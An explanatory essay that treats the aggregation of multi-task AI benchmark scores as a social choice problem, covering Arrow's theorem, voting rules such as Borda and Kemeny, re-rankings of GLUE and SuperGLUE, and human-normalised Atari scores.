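# Aggregating multi-task AI benchmarks into a single score as a social choice problem

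## Tasks as voters: the terms and Arrow's theorem

A multi-task benchmark is a collection of tests that researchers run on many machine-learning models to compare them. GLUE, one of the best known, combines nine datasets for language understanding, and larger suites combine hundreds of tasks. Each task yields a score for each model, often the percentage of questions it answers correctly. These scores form the score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per task. Most benchmarks publish a leaderboard, which lists the models from best to worst. Whoever runs the benchmark therefore has to choose an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns the score matrix into one ranking of the models.

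Social choice theory studies how voting methods combine individual voters' rankings of candidates into a collective ranking. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theory to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work from 2012 that framed benchmarking as a search for consensus among datasets. Zhang and Hardt also distinguish cardinal rules from ordinal ones. A cardinal rule uses the size of the scores, so a lead of thirty points counts for more than a lead of three. An ordinal rule uses only the order of the models on each task.

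### Four rules and one table

Let n be the number of tasks, and write s(i, j) for the score of model i on task j. Four rules cover most of the ground:

- The mean gives model i the value (s(i, 1) + s(i, 2) + … + s(i, n)) / n, and the highest value comes first.
- Borda count gives model i one point for every pair of a rival k and a task j with s(i, j) > s(k, j), and the highest total comes first.
- Pairwise majority puts model i above model k if s(i, j) > s(k, j) on more tasks than s(k, j) > s(i, j).
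- The minimum gives model i the smallest of its scores s(i, 1), …, s(i, n), and the highest of these comes first.

The mean and the minimum are cardinal rules; Borda count and pairwise majority are ordinal. (Several leaderboards print a mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, and without ties this gives the same ranking as Borda count.) A small invented score matrix is enough to make them disagree:

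| Model | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Mean | Borda points | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 56.25 | 2 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 52.5 | 6 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 55 | 45 | 51.25 | 4 | 45 |

The mean ranks A first, although A has the lowest score on three of the four tasks. A leads B by 55 points on T1 and trails it by 10, 10 and 20 on the others, so its total is 15 points higher and its mean 3.75 points higher. Borda count ranks B first. B gets two points for each of T2, T3 and T4, where it beats both rivals, while A's 95 on T1 gets the same two points that a 51 would. The minimum ranks C first. C is second on every task, but its lowest score, 45, is higher than the lowest score of either rival. Pairwise majority gives the same order as Borda count, B, C, A, because B beats both A and C on three of the four tasks and C beats A on three.

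These results all come from the same twelve numbers, and they differ because each rule defines doing well overall differently. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the difference between the mean and the minimum in terms of welfare economics. A utilitarian measure adds up everyone's utility, while an egalitarian one uses the utility of the person who is worst off. The paper observes that most benchmarks are utilitarian without stating it, and questions whether a high score on one task should make up for a low score on another. This property, called compensation, is complete under the mean, where a point gained on one task cancels a point lost on any other, and absent under the minimum. Borda count allows partial compensation, since a win on one task can offset a loss on another, but no task can contribute more points than there are rivals. As Rofin and colleagues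 also point out, Borda count assumes that the step from second place to first is worth the same as the step from third to second, whatever the underlying scores.

### Majorities that run in a circle

Of the four rules, pairwise majority looks the least arbitrary. It ignores the scale of the scores and, in comparing two models, ignores every other model. Its trouble is that it may fail to produce a ranking at all. Take three models X, Y and Z and three tasks P, Q and R with these orders, best first:

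| Task | Order |
|---|---|
| P | X, Y, Z |
| Q | Y, Z, X |
| R | Z, X, Y |

Model X beats model Y on tasks P and R, Y beats model Z on P and Q, and Z beats X on Q and R. Each comparison is a two-to-one result, but no ranking of the three models agrees with all of them. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

With this cycle, a company that replaces its model whenever a challenger beats it on more of the tasks would move from X to Z, from Z to Y, and from Y back to X, with an apparent improvement each time. If the company instead holds a knockout, the schedule decides the winner: Z wins if X and Y meet first, while X wins if Y and Z meet first. Borda count avoids the cycle in this case by giving each model three points, which makes a three-way tie.

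### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), opened with the same pattern, three voters choosing among disarmament, cold war and hot war, and asked whether some other method would escape the difficulty. He assumed that nobody can measure utility in a way that would help, so that rankings are all a method has to work with. Earlier writers had taken particular voting methods and studied their properties. Arrow started from properties that one might want and asked which methods have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in the form that later writers settled on, after the first publication in 1950 and Arrow's book of 1951. In benchmark terms they are:

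- Universal domain: the rule returns a result for every combination of orders that the tasks could possibly yield.
- A transitive ranking: the result is always an ordering of all the models, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Pareto: if one model beats another on every task, it stands above it in the overall ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single task whose strict order of any two models always becomes the overall order, whatever the other tasks show.
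- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

The theorem states that with three or more models and at least two tasks, no ordinal rule meets all five conditions. Meeting four is easy. Pairwise majority fails only the transitive ranking condition, and Borda count fails only IIA. A leaderboard that copies the order of T1 fails only non-dictatorship, and one that lists the models alphabetically fails only Pareto. With only two models, majority meets all five.

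The conflict between the conditions is easiest to see with three tasks. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) proves this case by checking every rule that IIA and Pareto allow. Under IIA, a rule can order models X and Y using only which tasks rank X ahead of Y, so it decides each pair of models separately. If all three tasks agree on a pair, Pareto requires the rule to give the same order. If they disagree, they split two to one, and the rule must follow either the majority or the single task.

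If a group of tasks prevails over the rest on one pair of models, it prevails on every pair. Suppose that the tasks in some group G rank X above Y, the remaining tasks rank Y above X, and the rule puts X above Y. Suppose also that, with a third model Z included, the tasks in G have the order Z, X, Y and the remaining tasks have the order Y, Z, X. Every task ranks Z above X, so by Pareto the rule does too. By IIA it still puts X above Y, so by transitivity it must put Z above Y, although only the tasks in G rank them that way. By IIA again, the rule must put Z above Y whenever exactly the tasks in G do. A similar argument replaces Y instead of X, and repeating these steps extends the result to every pair.

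That leaves three decisions, one for each task that might stand alone, and so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules:

- Three of the eight follow one and the same task in every disagreement, which makes that task a dictator.
- One always follows the two tasks against the one. This is pairwise majority, and the orders of P, Q and R in the table above produce a cycle.
- One always follows the lone task, and the same table produces the same cycle in reverse.
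- Three always contradict one particular task unless all the tasks agree. Say the task is P, and let P have the order Z, Y, X, Q the order Y, Z, X, and R the order Z, X, Y. All three have Z above X, so Z goes above X. P has Y above X, so X goes above Y. P has Z above Y, so Y goes above Z. The verdicts run in a circle once more.

So only the dictatorships always yield a ranking. Adding models does not help, since the tasks could disagree about three models and agree about the rest. D'Antoni also proves the result for any larger number of tasks. Checking the rules by hand soon becomes impractical, since four tasks leave 128 candidate rules and six leave more than two billion. He assumes that tasks never produce ties. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) extends the argument to rankings with ties.

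The proof relies most heavily on IIA, which is also the condition that writers on social choice have disputed most. Its defenders argue that it prevents a kind of manipulation possible under Borda count, where a voter can help a favourite by insincerely ranking the strongest rival last. Its critics answer that the "irrelevant" alternatives may be relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gerry Mackie's argument that, in the American presidential election of 2000, IIA would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank George W. Bush against Al Gore, though Nader was on the ballot. A similar argument supports using Borda count for benchmarks. If twenty models fall between B and C on a task, that is some evidence that the gap between B and C is large, and an ordinal rule has no other information about the gap's size. The strength of this evidence depends on which models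 are included, because many near-identical models can fit within a gap of half a point.

Arrow's theorem does not cover cardinal rules such as the mean, because they use the size of the scores, which Arrow had excluded. Using sizes allows the mean to always produce a ranking and to order any two models by their own scores alone, so a third model's scores cannot affect their order. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that using sizes is not enough to escape the impossibility. The sizes must also be comparable across voters, so that a point on T1 means the same as a point on T4. Whether scores on different tasks are comparable in this way is an empirical question, and it is doubtful that they are for many benchmarks.

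### Three changes that look irrelevant

People who complain that a leaderboard moved for no good reason may have quite different events in mind. Someone may have added a model, or altered the scale or the noise level of a task without altering the order of the models on it, or put a second copy of a task into the suite. The four rules respond differently to each. What matters in every case is the order of the models that were already on the list:

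| Change | Mean | Minimum | Borda count | Pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a model | stays | stays | can change | stays |
| Rescaling a task or adding noise to it | can change | can change | stays | stays |
| Adding copies of a task | can change | stays | can change | can change |

Start with added models. Let D, E and F join the four-task example, with scores of 46, 44 and 42 on T1 and scores below 30 on everything else. Nobody would choose any of them. On T1, however, they fall between C and B, so that C gains three Borda points there and B gains none. On the other tasks A, B and C gain three points each. The totals become 16 for C, 15 for B and 14 for A, and C has taken first place from B without any change in either model's scores. Pairwise majority still has B above C by three tasks to one. A single added model can be enough in other tables. Zhang and Hardt construct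 nine tasks on which two models tie with ten wins each; a fourth model joins, no task changes its order of the original three, and the tie becomes 19 wins to 16. (Their text prints 17 for the lower figure, but the orders they list give 16, and the ranking is the same either way.)

Noise can change the rankings that cardinal rules produce. Suppose T1 consists of multiple-choice questions with four options, and someone replaces the answer key for a random half of them with random answers. Every model's expected score on those questions is 25 per cent, so its new score on T1 is half the old one plus 12.5. The scores of 95, 40 and 50 become 60, 32.5 and 37.5, which leaves the order on T1 unchanged. But the means are now 47.5 for A, 50.6 for B and 48.1 for C, and A has dropped from first place to last. This happens because the noise halves the gaps between models on T1; the 12.5 points from chance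 are added to every model's score and don't affect the ranking. The ranking by minimum stays the same with this much noise. If nine-tenths of the key is random, however, B and C fall to 26.5 and 27.5 on T1, below A's 30 on T4, and A comes first by the minimum. Zhang and Hardt test cardinal benchmarks with this kind of noise, arguing that a task with some random labels should still rank models in the same way.

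Duplicating a task gives it more weight. Three extra copies of T1 bring the Borda totals to 8 for A, 7 for C and 6 for B, which reverses the original order. Pairwise majority changes in the same way because T1 now supplies four of the seven tasks. Two extra copies of T2 are enough to lift B above A in the mean, by 55 to 54.2. The minimum stays the same because repeating a score cannot lower it. A task with new content adds evidence that the benchmark lacked, so it can reasonably change the ranking. The hard cases in practice are tasks that are partly new and partly repeat what the suite already contains.

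Arrow's IIA applies only to added models. Noise and rescaling cannot affect an ordinal rule, and the theorem holds the set of voters fixed, so it does not cover added tasks. Applying IIA to added models still needs some care, because Arrow also held the set of candidates fixed and compared different rankings of them. He illustrated the condition with a candidate who dies after the poll. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this example seems not to fit the condition, because the death removes an option but changes nobody's preferences. Adding a model likewise changes the options but not how each task ranks the existing models. Zhang and Hardt cover this case by stating IIA for any two lists of models, of any length.

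Borda count fails the strict version too. Suppose one task ranks four models A, B, C, D and two tasks rank them B, A, C, D, which gives B eight points and A seven. If C and D improve enough to pass B but not A on the first task, B drops to six points and A takes the lead, even though every task still orders A and B as before.

### Where the analogy with voting is weak

Arrow's universal domain condition suits voters, who could have held other opinions, because the method has to be chosen before anyone knows what they will want. But a task, once written, ranks a given set of models in only one way. The philosopher Susan Hurley raised this objection to applying Arrow's theorem to moral criteria, whose rankings of the alternatives are fixed, and it applies to benchmarks too. Non-dictatorship also serves no purpose for a fixed table. Borda count on the original four-task example gives B, C, A,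 which is the order on T2, but T2 is not a dictator in any troubling sense because its order only matches the result.

Zhang and Hardt instead get the variety of orders that the theorem requires from the models. A benchmark has to rank whatever models people submit, and different lists of models can produce different patterns of orders. This is a reasonable reply, since leaderboards do run for years with a changing field, though the patterns that occur may still fall far short of every logically possible one. Gordienko and colleagues reject universal domain as an assumption for benchmarks because real results show only a narrow range of patterns, and they look for regularities in the results under which pairwise majority produces no cycles.

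A weaker concern applies even to a single table. In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of the theorem that replace IIA with a condition on one profile of rankings: if two pairs of alternatives show the same pattern of wins, the overall ranking must order both pairs the same way. Borda count violates this condition in the table with D, E and F. B loses to both A and C on T1 and beats both on the other three tasks, yet Borda count ranks B above A and below C.

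Tasks also differ from voters in that they need not count equally. Each citizen gets one vote because citizens have equal standing, even if some of them think alike. But two tasks that measure the same skill may be one measurement counted twice. The designer chooses which tasks to include and may have good reason to weight them differently. Rofin and colleagues offer a version of their rules that weights each task in a group by one divided by the size of the group, so that three textual inference tasks together count no more than two question answering tasks. The designer may even want something close to a dictator, such as a safety test that a model must pass before its other results matter. Equal weighting is also a choice, and the designer should justify it like any other.

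Finally, tasks have no interests. A leaderboard that ignores T1 is not unfair to it, so the case for a condition such as Pareto has to rest on what the scores show about the models. Tasks also cannot vote strategically, as people can. When critics told Borda that his method invited insincere ballots, he reportedly answered that he had designed it for honest people. In a benchmark, the developers of the candidate models are the ones with a motive to cheat. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) models manipulation as developers deliberately training a model on the benchmark's own datasets. It assigns each task a cost of manipulation because tasks differ in size, complexity and the computing power needed to train on them.

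## GLUE and SuperGLUE: the mean score, and the same results under voting rules

GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE both ranked models by a plain mean of task scores. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) uses existing datasets of written English covering grammaticality, sentiment, paraphrase and textual inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Most use accuracy, the percentage of correct answers. The paraphrase tasks MRPC and QQP add F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are, uses two correlations with human ratings. CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, uses the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for uninformed guessing.

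The team combined these into one number by multiplying each metric by 100, averaging the metrics within each task and then averaging the nine task scores. On QQP, for example, their simplest neural network had an accuracy of 81.7 and an F1 of 61.4, so 71.55 went into the overall mean. Averaging within tasks first keeps a task with two metrics from counting twice.

In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) applied the same method to eight harder tasks. They fell back on equal weights because they lacked "a fair criterion with which to weight the contributions of each task". One reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) asked whether overlap between the tasks might bias the overall metric, and the authors' reply satisfied the reviewer. The same question applies to GLUE, where four of the nine tasks are forms of textual inference and so hold four-ninths of the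 weight.

The single score became popular, and *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how the field came to treat these suites as a general marker of progress in language processing. OpenAI's GPT scored 72.8 on GLUE and Google's BERT scored 80.2. By July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4, above the estimate of 87.1 for people without expert training. Researchers responded with SuperGLUE, whose strongest baseline, built on BERT, scored 71.5 against a human estimate of 89.8, but later systems closed that gap too. Codesota's *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, an unsigned tracking page and so a weak source, dates the last significant change to October 2022, with top scores just above 91, and reports that the developers of frontier models no longer submit results.

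### What a point is worth

The mean makes sense only if points are comparable across tasks, the condition that Sen identified, and GLUE's mix of metrics makes that doubtful. Guessing yields about 50 on a balanced two-class task scored by accuracy, but 0 on CoLA, which is scored by Matthews correlation. If a model's errors fall evenly on two equally common classes, an accuracy of p corresponds to a Matthews correlation of 2p − 1, so each extra point of accuracy adds two points of Matthews correlation. Switching such a task from one metric to the other would double or halve its influence on the mean without changing the models' answers.

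Two of SuperGLUE's baselines got very different F1 scores on the MultiRC task, although neither could do it. Each MultiRC question comes with a paragraph and several candidate answers, any number of which may be right. The metrics are F1 over all the candidate answers and exact match, the percentage of questions for which a model judges every candidate correctly. A baseline that always predicts the most frequent label scored 61.1 on F1 and 0.3 on exact match. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, scored 0.0 and 0.4. The F1 scores probably differ because one accepted nearly every candidate answer and the other rejected nearly every one. This difference puts the most-frequent-label baseline 30.5 points ahead on MultiRC, which amounts to 3.8 points on the overall mean, where it leads by 47.1 to 44.3. With exact match as the only metric for MultiRC, the bag-of-words model would have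 led the overall mean by about a point.

Even if all tasks used the same metric, equal weights would not give them equal influence. A task on which every model has the same score adds a constant to every mean and cannot affect the ranking. WNLI was such a task when GLUE was released. No baseline beat the 65.1 per cent scored by always choosing the more common answer, so Wang and colleagues entered 65.1 for all of them.

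The table below covers the 17 baselines tested in 2018. The last column, calculated from their scores, gives each task's share of the variance in the overall score. This share is the covariance between the task's scores and the models' totals, divided by the variance of the totals. The shares add up to 100 per cent, apart from rounding. A task has a large share if its scores vary widely and rise and fall with the total.

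| Task | Metric | Lowest score | Highest score | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Matthews correlation | 0.0 | 35.0 | 41% |
| MNLI | accuracy on two test sets | 56.2 | 76.8 | 18% |
| SST-2 | accuracy | 80.0 | 90.4 | 11% |
| STS-B | two correlations | 54.0 | 79.3 | 8% |
| QQP | accuracy and F1 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 7% |
| QNLI | accuracy | 70.8 | 79.8 | 7% |
| MRPC | accuracy and F1 | 74.2 | 81.4 | 5% |
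| RTE | accuracy | 50.1 | 59.2 | 4% |
| WNLI | accuracy | 65.1 | 65.1 | 0% |

CoLA has a ninth of the weight but two-fifths of the influence. STS-B has the second-widest range but only a modest share of the influence, because the models that do well on it often don't do well elsewhere. Nobody decided that grammaticality, which CoLA tests, should matter ten times as much as RTE. The difference results from the choice of metric and the abilities of the models that happened to be on the list, so the shares will change as models improve, even if the formula stays the same.

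Two of the baselines repeat the pattern of the four-task example, where A's one large lead over B outweighs three smaller losses. A network trained on all nine tasks with CoVe word vectors has a mean of 62.9, and DisSent, a pretrained sentence encoder, has 62.0. DisSent is better on five of the eight tasks where their scores differ, by between 1.8 and 3.7 points. But the CoVe network leads by 13.6 points on CoLA, almost 7 on MNLI and 1.7 on QQP. Without CoLA, DisSent's mean would be higher by 0.6 of a point.

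### Kemeny's ranking and a shortcut to it

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, object to averaging metrics with different scales. They argue that rescaling doesn't solve the problem, because some metrics have no upper bound and a common scale would still ignore how hard each task is. They propose an ordinal rule, ideally the Kemeny consensus, which is the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, counting one each time a task puts two models in the opposite order.

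In the four-task example, the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements is B, C, A. Three tasks have exactly that order, and T1 (A, C, B) disagrees on all three pairs, so the total is 3. Every other ranking has at least 5 disagreements. For tasks P, Q and R, whose majorities formed a Condorcet cycle, three rankings tie with 4 disagreements and the other three have 5.

Colombo and colleagues report that Young and Levenglick proved that only the Kemeny rule combines three properties: the order in which the tasks are listed makes no difference; if two separate groups of tasks lead to the same result, the groups together also lead to it; and a model that beats each of its rivals on a majority of tasks comes first. The rule also has a statistical justification. If there is one true ranking and each task yields a noisy copy of it, with copies less probable the more pairs they reverse (the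 Mallows model), then the Kemeny consensus is the ranking that makes the observed results most likely. The Mallows model is a strong assumption for a benchmark because it treats all disagreement between tasks as error, although benchmarks usually include different tasks to measure different skills.

Finding the Kemeny consensus can be very slow. Three models have 6 possible rankings, ten have 3,628,800, and the 105 GLUE systems in the paper's data have about 10^168. An algorithm doesn't have to check every ranking, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and few experts expect to find one.

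Colombo and colleagues therefore use Borda count as an approximation. Its ranking has at most five times the minimum number of disagreements, and a comparison they cite found it accurate and about ten times faster than the alternatives. But that guarantee is loose, and Borda count does not keep the majority property. In the four-task example, adding D, E and F moves C into first place under Borda count, while the Kemeny consensus keeps B first because of B's majorities. Colombo and colleagues' experiments test Borda count, so they provide little direct evidence about Kemeny's rule.

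The experiments use more than 270,000 scores. For comparisons across whole tasks, the data come from GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME, a benchmark that covers many languages:

| Benchmark | Systems | Same winner as the mean | Top 3 in common | Top 10 in common | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 105 | yes | 3 | 8 | 0.92 |
| SuperGLUE | 24 | yes | 3 | 9 | 0.91 |
| XTREME | 15 | yes | 2 | 9 | 0.82 |

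Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.92 means about 96 per cent of pairs keep their order. The winner never changed, but some lower positions did. On XTREME, a system called PolyGlot was third by the mean and sixth by Borda count.

The Borda count for GLUE also seems to give some tasks more weight than others. The leading system has 1,430 points, but a system that beat all 104 rivals on all nine tasks would have only 936. The count must therefore include at least 14 rankings, presumably one for each of GLUE's 13 metrics and one for its diagnostic test. If so, tasks with two metrics counted twice. GLUE averages the metrics within each task to prevent this.

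Colombo and colleagues also argue that Borda count is more robust than the mean. They simulated 20 systems with a known true order on 20 tasks, then reversed the order on some of the tasks. The mean's ranking had an error above 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, after 2, 3 or 5 tasks were reversed, depending on how far apart the systems were. The better of two Borda procedures reached that error only after 10 or 11 tasks were reversed.

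But the simulation's design puts the mean at a disadvantage. On an ordinary task, neighbouring systems differ by φ points on average, where φ is at most 1. On a reversed task, they differ by a full point in the wrong direction. With k reversed tasks, the total gap between neighbours is (20 − k)φ − k, which becomes negative once k exceeds 20φ/(1 + φ). If φ is 0.2, that happens at the fourth reversed task. If φ is 1, it takes more than ten. Most of the tasks are then reversed, and no rule that weights tasks equally could be expected to recover the true order. The mean failed early because the reversed tasks had the wider spread. This sensitivity to spread is a real weakness, and it also gives CoLA its influence, but the simulation shows little about how the mean handles bad tasks with ordinary spread.

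In another test, they dropped tasks at random and recomputed the rankings. The Borda ranking changed less than the ranking by mean score. This is evidence only of stability, which doesn't show that a ranking reflects performance. An alphabetical list of systems, for example, wouldn't change at all when tasks are dropped.

The disagreements were much larger when they ranked systems on each test item. They used nine datasets for evaluating generated text, such as summaries, image descriptions and translations, and treated several metrics as tasks. They compared the mean with a single Borda count over all items and metrics, and with a Borda count within each metric followed by another across metrics. On eight of the nine datasets, the three procedures chose three different winners. The two Borda procedures hardly agreed with each other, with tau between −0.08 and 0.28, which is odd because both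 add up the same item rankings and differ only in an intermediate step. The results for whole tasks therefore seem more reliable.

### Eight voting rules on the same leaderboards

Borda count is only one voting rule. Rofin and colleagues offer eight rules in three classes: rules that give points for positions, rules that repeat a scoring step to break ties or eliminate models, and rules based on pairwise majority. They illustrate the rules with an invented leaderboard of five tasks and four models. The models, here called K, L, M and N, rank as follows on the five tasks, best first: K L M N, K M N L, L N M K, M L N K and N L M K.

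| Class | Rule | What wins | Winner here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Plurality | most first places | K |
| Scoring | Borda | most points, falling by one per place | L |
| Scoring | Dowdall | most points, with 1 for first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on | K and L tie |
| Iterative | Threshold | fewest last places, then fewest places in the bottom two if there is a tie | M |
| Iterative | Baldwin | last one left after repeatedly removing the lowest Borda total | L |
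| Majority | Condorcet | a majority against every rival, if any model has one | L |
| Majority | Copeland | most rivals beaten, minus rivals lost to | L |
| Majority | Minimax | smallest worst defeat | L |

K has the most first places and the most last places, while M is never last. The authors recommend Plurality to users who want the best systems on individual tasks, and Threshold to those who want few poor results.

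They then re-ranked 30 entries from GLUE, 22 from SuperGLUE and 7 from VALUE, a video and language benchmark, with the human baseline as one of the candidates. On GLUE, the system with the highest mean (91.18) also beat each of the other 29 entries by pairwise majority, and it stayed first under Borda, Dowdall, Copeland and Minimax. The top four were in the same order under Borda as under the mean. Under the Threshold rule, StructBERT+CLEVER won instead. The human baseline rose the most, from 15th by the mean to second under Plurality and Dowdall, because people still had the best score on tasks such as RTE and MNLI.

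On SuperGLUE the winner depended on the rule. By the mean, the ERNIE system was first with 90.62 and the human baseline was fourth with 89.79. Borda count also put ERNIE first, by 155 to 154.5. Plurality, Dowdall and Copeland put the human baseline first, Threshold chose T5+UDG, and Minimax had a tie between ERNIE and the human baseline. There was no Condorcet winner because ERNIE and the human baseline drew head to head, not because of a cycle. The draw can be inferred from the Copeland scores. The human baseline had 20 more wins than losses against 21 rivals, which is possible only with 20 wins and one draw. ERNIE was also undefeated, so the draw must have been between those two.

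VALUE had human scores for only about half of its 11 tasks, so the human baseline had no mean over all the tasks. The three rules based on pairwise majority can compare two models on the tasks for which both have scores, and they all ranked the human baseline first, though on little evidence. Among the six systems with complete scores, the same one won under every rule. It had the best score on nine of the 11 tasks, so there was little room for the rules to produce different winners.

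Some of the paper's figures for entire rankings should be read with caution. It reports a tau of 0.24 between the Borda count and mean rankings on SuperGLUE, but it also reports that both rankings have the same systems in the top three, top five, bottom five and bottom seven. At most 60 of the 231 pairs of systems can then be in opposite orders, so tau cannot be lower than 0.48. Colombo and colleagues' figure of 0.91, for a slightly larger set of systems, is more plausible. The changes at the top of the rankings do not depend on these correlations.

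Rofin and colleagues also tested the effect of missing scores by deleting scores at random 100 times and measuring how well the top seven kept its original order. Copeland's ranking was the most stable on GLUE and SuperGLUE. On VALUE, where the systems differ little, Copeland did about as well as the mean, and Minimax did worst. For the mean, they filled each gap with a median, whereas Copeland and Minimax skip any comparison that lacks a score. Some of the mean's instability may therefore come from the medians, and better estimates of the missing scores might have reduced it.

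A further trial shows that voting rules do not remove the problem of weights. The team fine-tuned seven models on GLUE and ranked them on performance, efficiency and social bias. DeBERTa had the highest mean for performance. An unweighted Borda count over all the criteria favoured DistilRoBERTa and DistilBERT, small models trained to imitate larger ones. The count included four efficiency measures for every task (power, run time, processor use and estimated carbon footprint), which are nearly copies of one another. With weights of 0.4 for performance and 0.3 each for efficiency and bias, DistilBERT came first. When the team kept these weights but voted within each group of criteria before combining the groups, ALBERT came first.

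### Whether a different winner counts against the mean

When a voting rule picks a different winner, that does not show that the mean was wrong, because, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a correct ranking to compare the rules with. The SuperGLUE result illustrates a disagreement about what to value. According to Wang and colleagues, people score 100 on two of the eight tasks, COPA and WSC, so a system can at best tie with them there. On MultiRC, people average only 66.9 across the two metrics, so a system can beat them by up to 33 points. A system can therefore trail people on most tasks and still have the higher mean. Someone who wants the most correct answers over a mixed workload has reason to prefer that system, but anyone asking whether machines have caught up with people at language has more reason to count the tasks on which people are still ahead.

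Such disagreements have limits. Rofin and colleagues searched for task weights that would let a given system beat or draw with every rival by weighted majority. They found such weights for 10 of 22 entries on SuperGLUE, but only 9 of 97 on GLUE. One of the 10 SuperGLUE entries was T5, with half the weight on the BoolQ task and half on the exact-match score of MultiRC. The other 88 GLUE entries cannot take first place under this kind of vote, whatever the weights.

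An advantage of the mean is that it keeps the size of differences, which helps to separate real leads from noise. GLUE's WNLI task has 146 test examples, so an accuracy near 95 per cent has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If two strong systems are half a point apart on this task, their order is close to chance. Borda count and pairwise majority still treat that result as a full win, while it adds only about 0.06 of a point to the gap between the systems' means. This matters on a mature leaderboard, where the top systems are close together. The first seven on GLUE had means between 90.48 and 91.18.

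Under the mean, the order of two models doesn't depend on which other models are listed, and this matters in practice too. When Rofin and colleagues added GLUE systems one at a time, the order of the first two never changed under the mean, but it changed about eight times per run under Borda count. The mean is also easy to interpret, as the expected score on a task drawn at random from the suite.

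All of these advantages depend on the points being comparable, but we can check how much a particular ranking depends on that. The CoVe network's lead over DisSent disappears without CoLA, and the order of two SuperGLUE baselines reverses without one of MultiRC's metrics, so neither result is very reliable. By contrast, GLUE's top system beat every rival by pairwise majority, and rescaling the tasks can't change that.

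## Atari and the Open LLM Leaderboard: averages of normalised scores

When points on different tasks are not comparable, evaluators usually rescale each task's scores before averaging them. A normalised average expresses each score relative to reference points, such as random guessing and human performance, and then takes the mean. Atari games and the second Open LLM Leaderboard are two prominent examples, and in both the reference points act as weights.

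### Human-normalised scores

In reinforcement learning, a program known as an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have long tested agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of games for the Atari 2600 console. The games' raw scores have no common scale. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists about 100 points on Boxing and 1.5 million on Atlantis for the same agent, so in a plain mean a change of one per cent on Atlantis would outweigh the entire Boxing score. Researchers therefore convert each score to a human-normalised score:

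(agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the score from random play and "human" is a human tester's score. The normalised score is 0 for random play and 1, or 100 per cent, for the human tester.

Subtracting the random score in the numerator has no effect on a ranking by the mean, because it cancels when two agents are compared. On any one game, the normalised scores of agents A and B differ by (A − B) / (human − random). The denominator acts as a weight, which is large for games on which the human tester did barely better than random play. The formula also sets no limit on how far an agent can exceed the tester.

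A few games can dominate the mean of normalised scores. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, report that two agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, have normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond. In a mean over 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds as much as raising fifty other games from random to human level. Skiing, by contrast, can add little to an agent's mean, however well the agent plays. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, give Skiing scores of −17,098.1 for random play, −4,336.9 for the human tester and −3,272 for the best possible result, so even perfect play has a normalised score of only 1.08.

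Many papers instead report the median, the score on the middle game. With 57 games, the median does not depend on how far the 28 best results lie above it or how far the 28 worst lie below it. James Bond therefore cannot dominate, but an agent could score zero on its 28 worst games without changing its median.

### Agent57 and MuZero

DeepMind's Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard set. Badia and colleagues compared it with several others, including MuZero, a DeepMind agent from 2019. All figures except the number of games are percentages of the human baseline:

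| Measure | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766.25 | 5,661.84 |
| Median | 1,933.49 | 2,381.51 |
| Capped mean | 100.00 | 89.92 |
| Games above the human baseline | 57 | 51 |
| 40th percentile of games | 1,091.07 | 1,172.90 |
| 30th percentile | 614.65 | 503.05 |
| 10th percentile | 184.35 | 75.74 |
| 5th percentile | 116.67 | 0.03 |

MuZero has the higher mean and median, but Agent57 has the higher capped mean, which limits each game's score to between 0 and 100 per cent before averaging. MuZero's capped mean of 89.92 per cent also shows how badly it did on its six weakest games. Its capped scores across all 57 games total about 5,125. The 51 games above the human baseline contribute 5,100, so the other six contribute about 25, an average of about 4 per cent of human level. On Venture, MuZero did no better than random play. Yet raising all six games to the human baseline would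 add little more than 10 points to its mean of 5,662.

Badia and colleagues consider the capped mean the better description of general ability because it emphasises the games on which an agent is below human level. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to test competence across many games, but an agent at 101 per cent on every game gets the same capped mean as one at 1,000 per cent on every game, so the measure fails Arrow's Pareto condition. Agent57 already has the highest possible capped mean, although Badia and colleagues note that current agents are still far from optimal play on some games.

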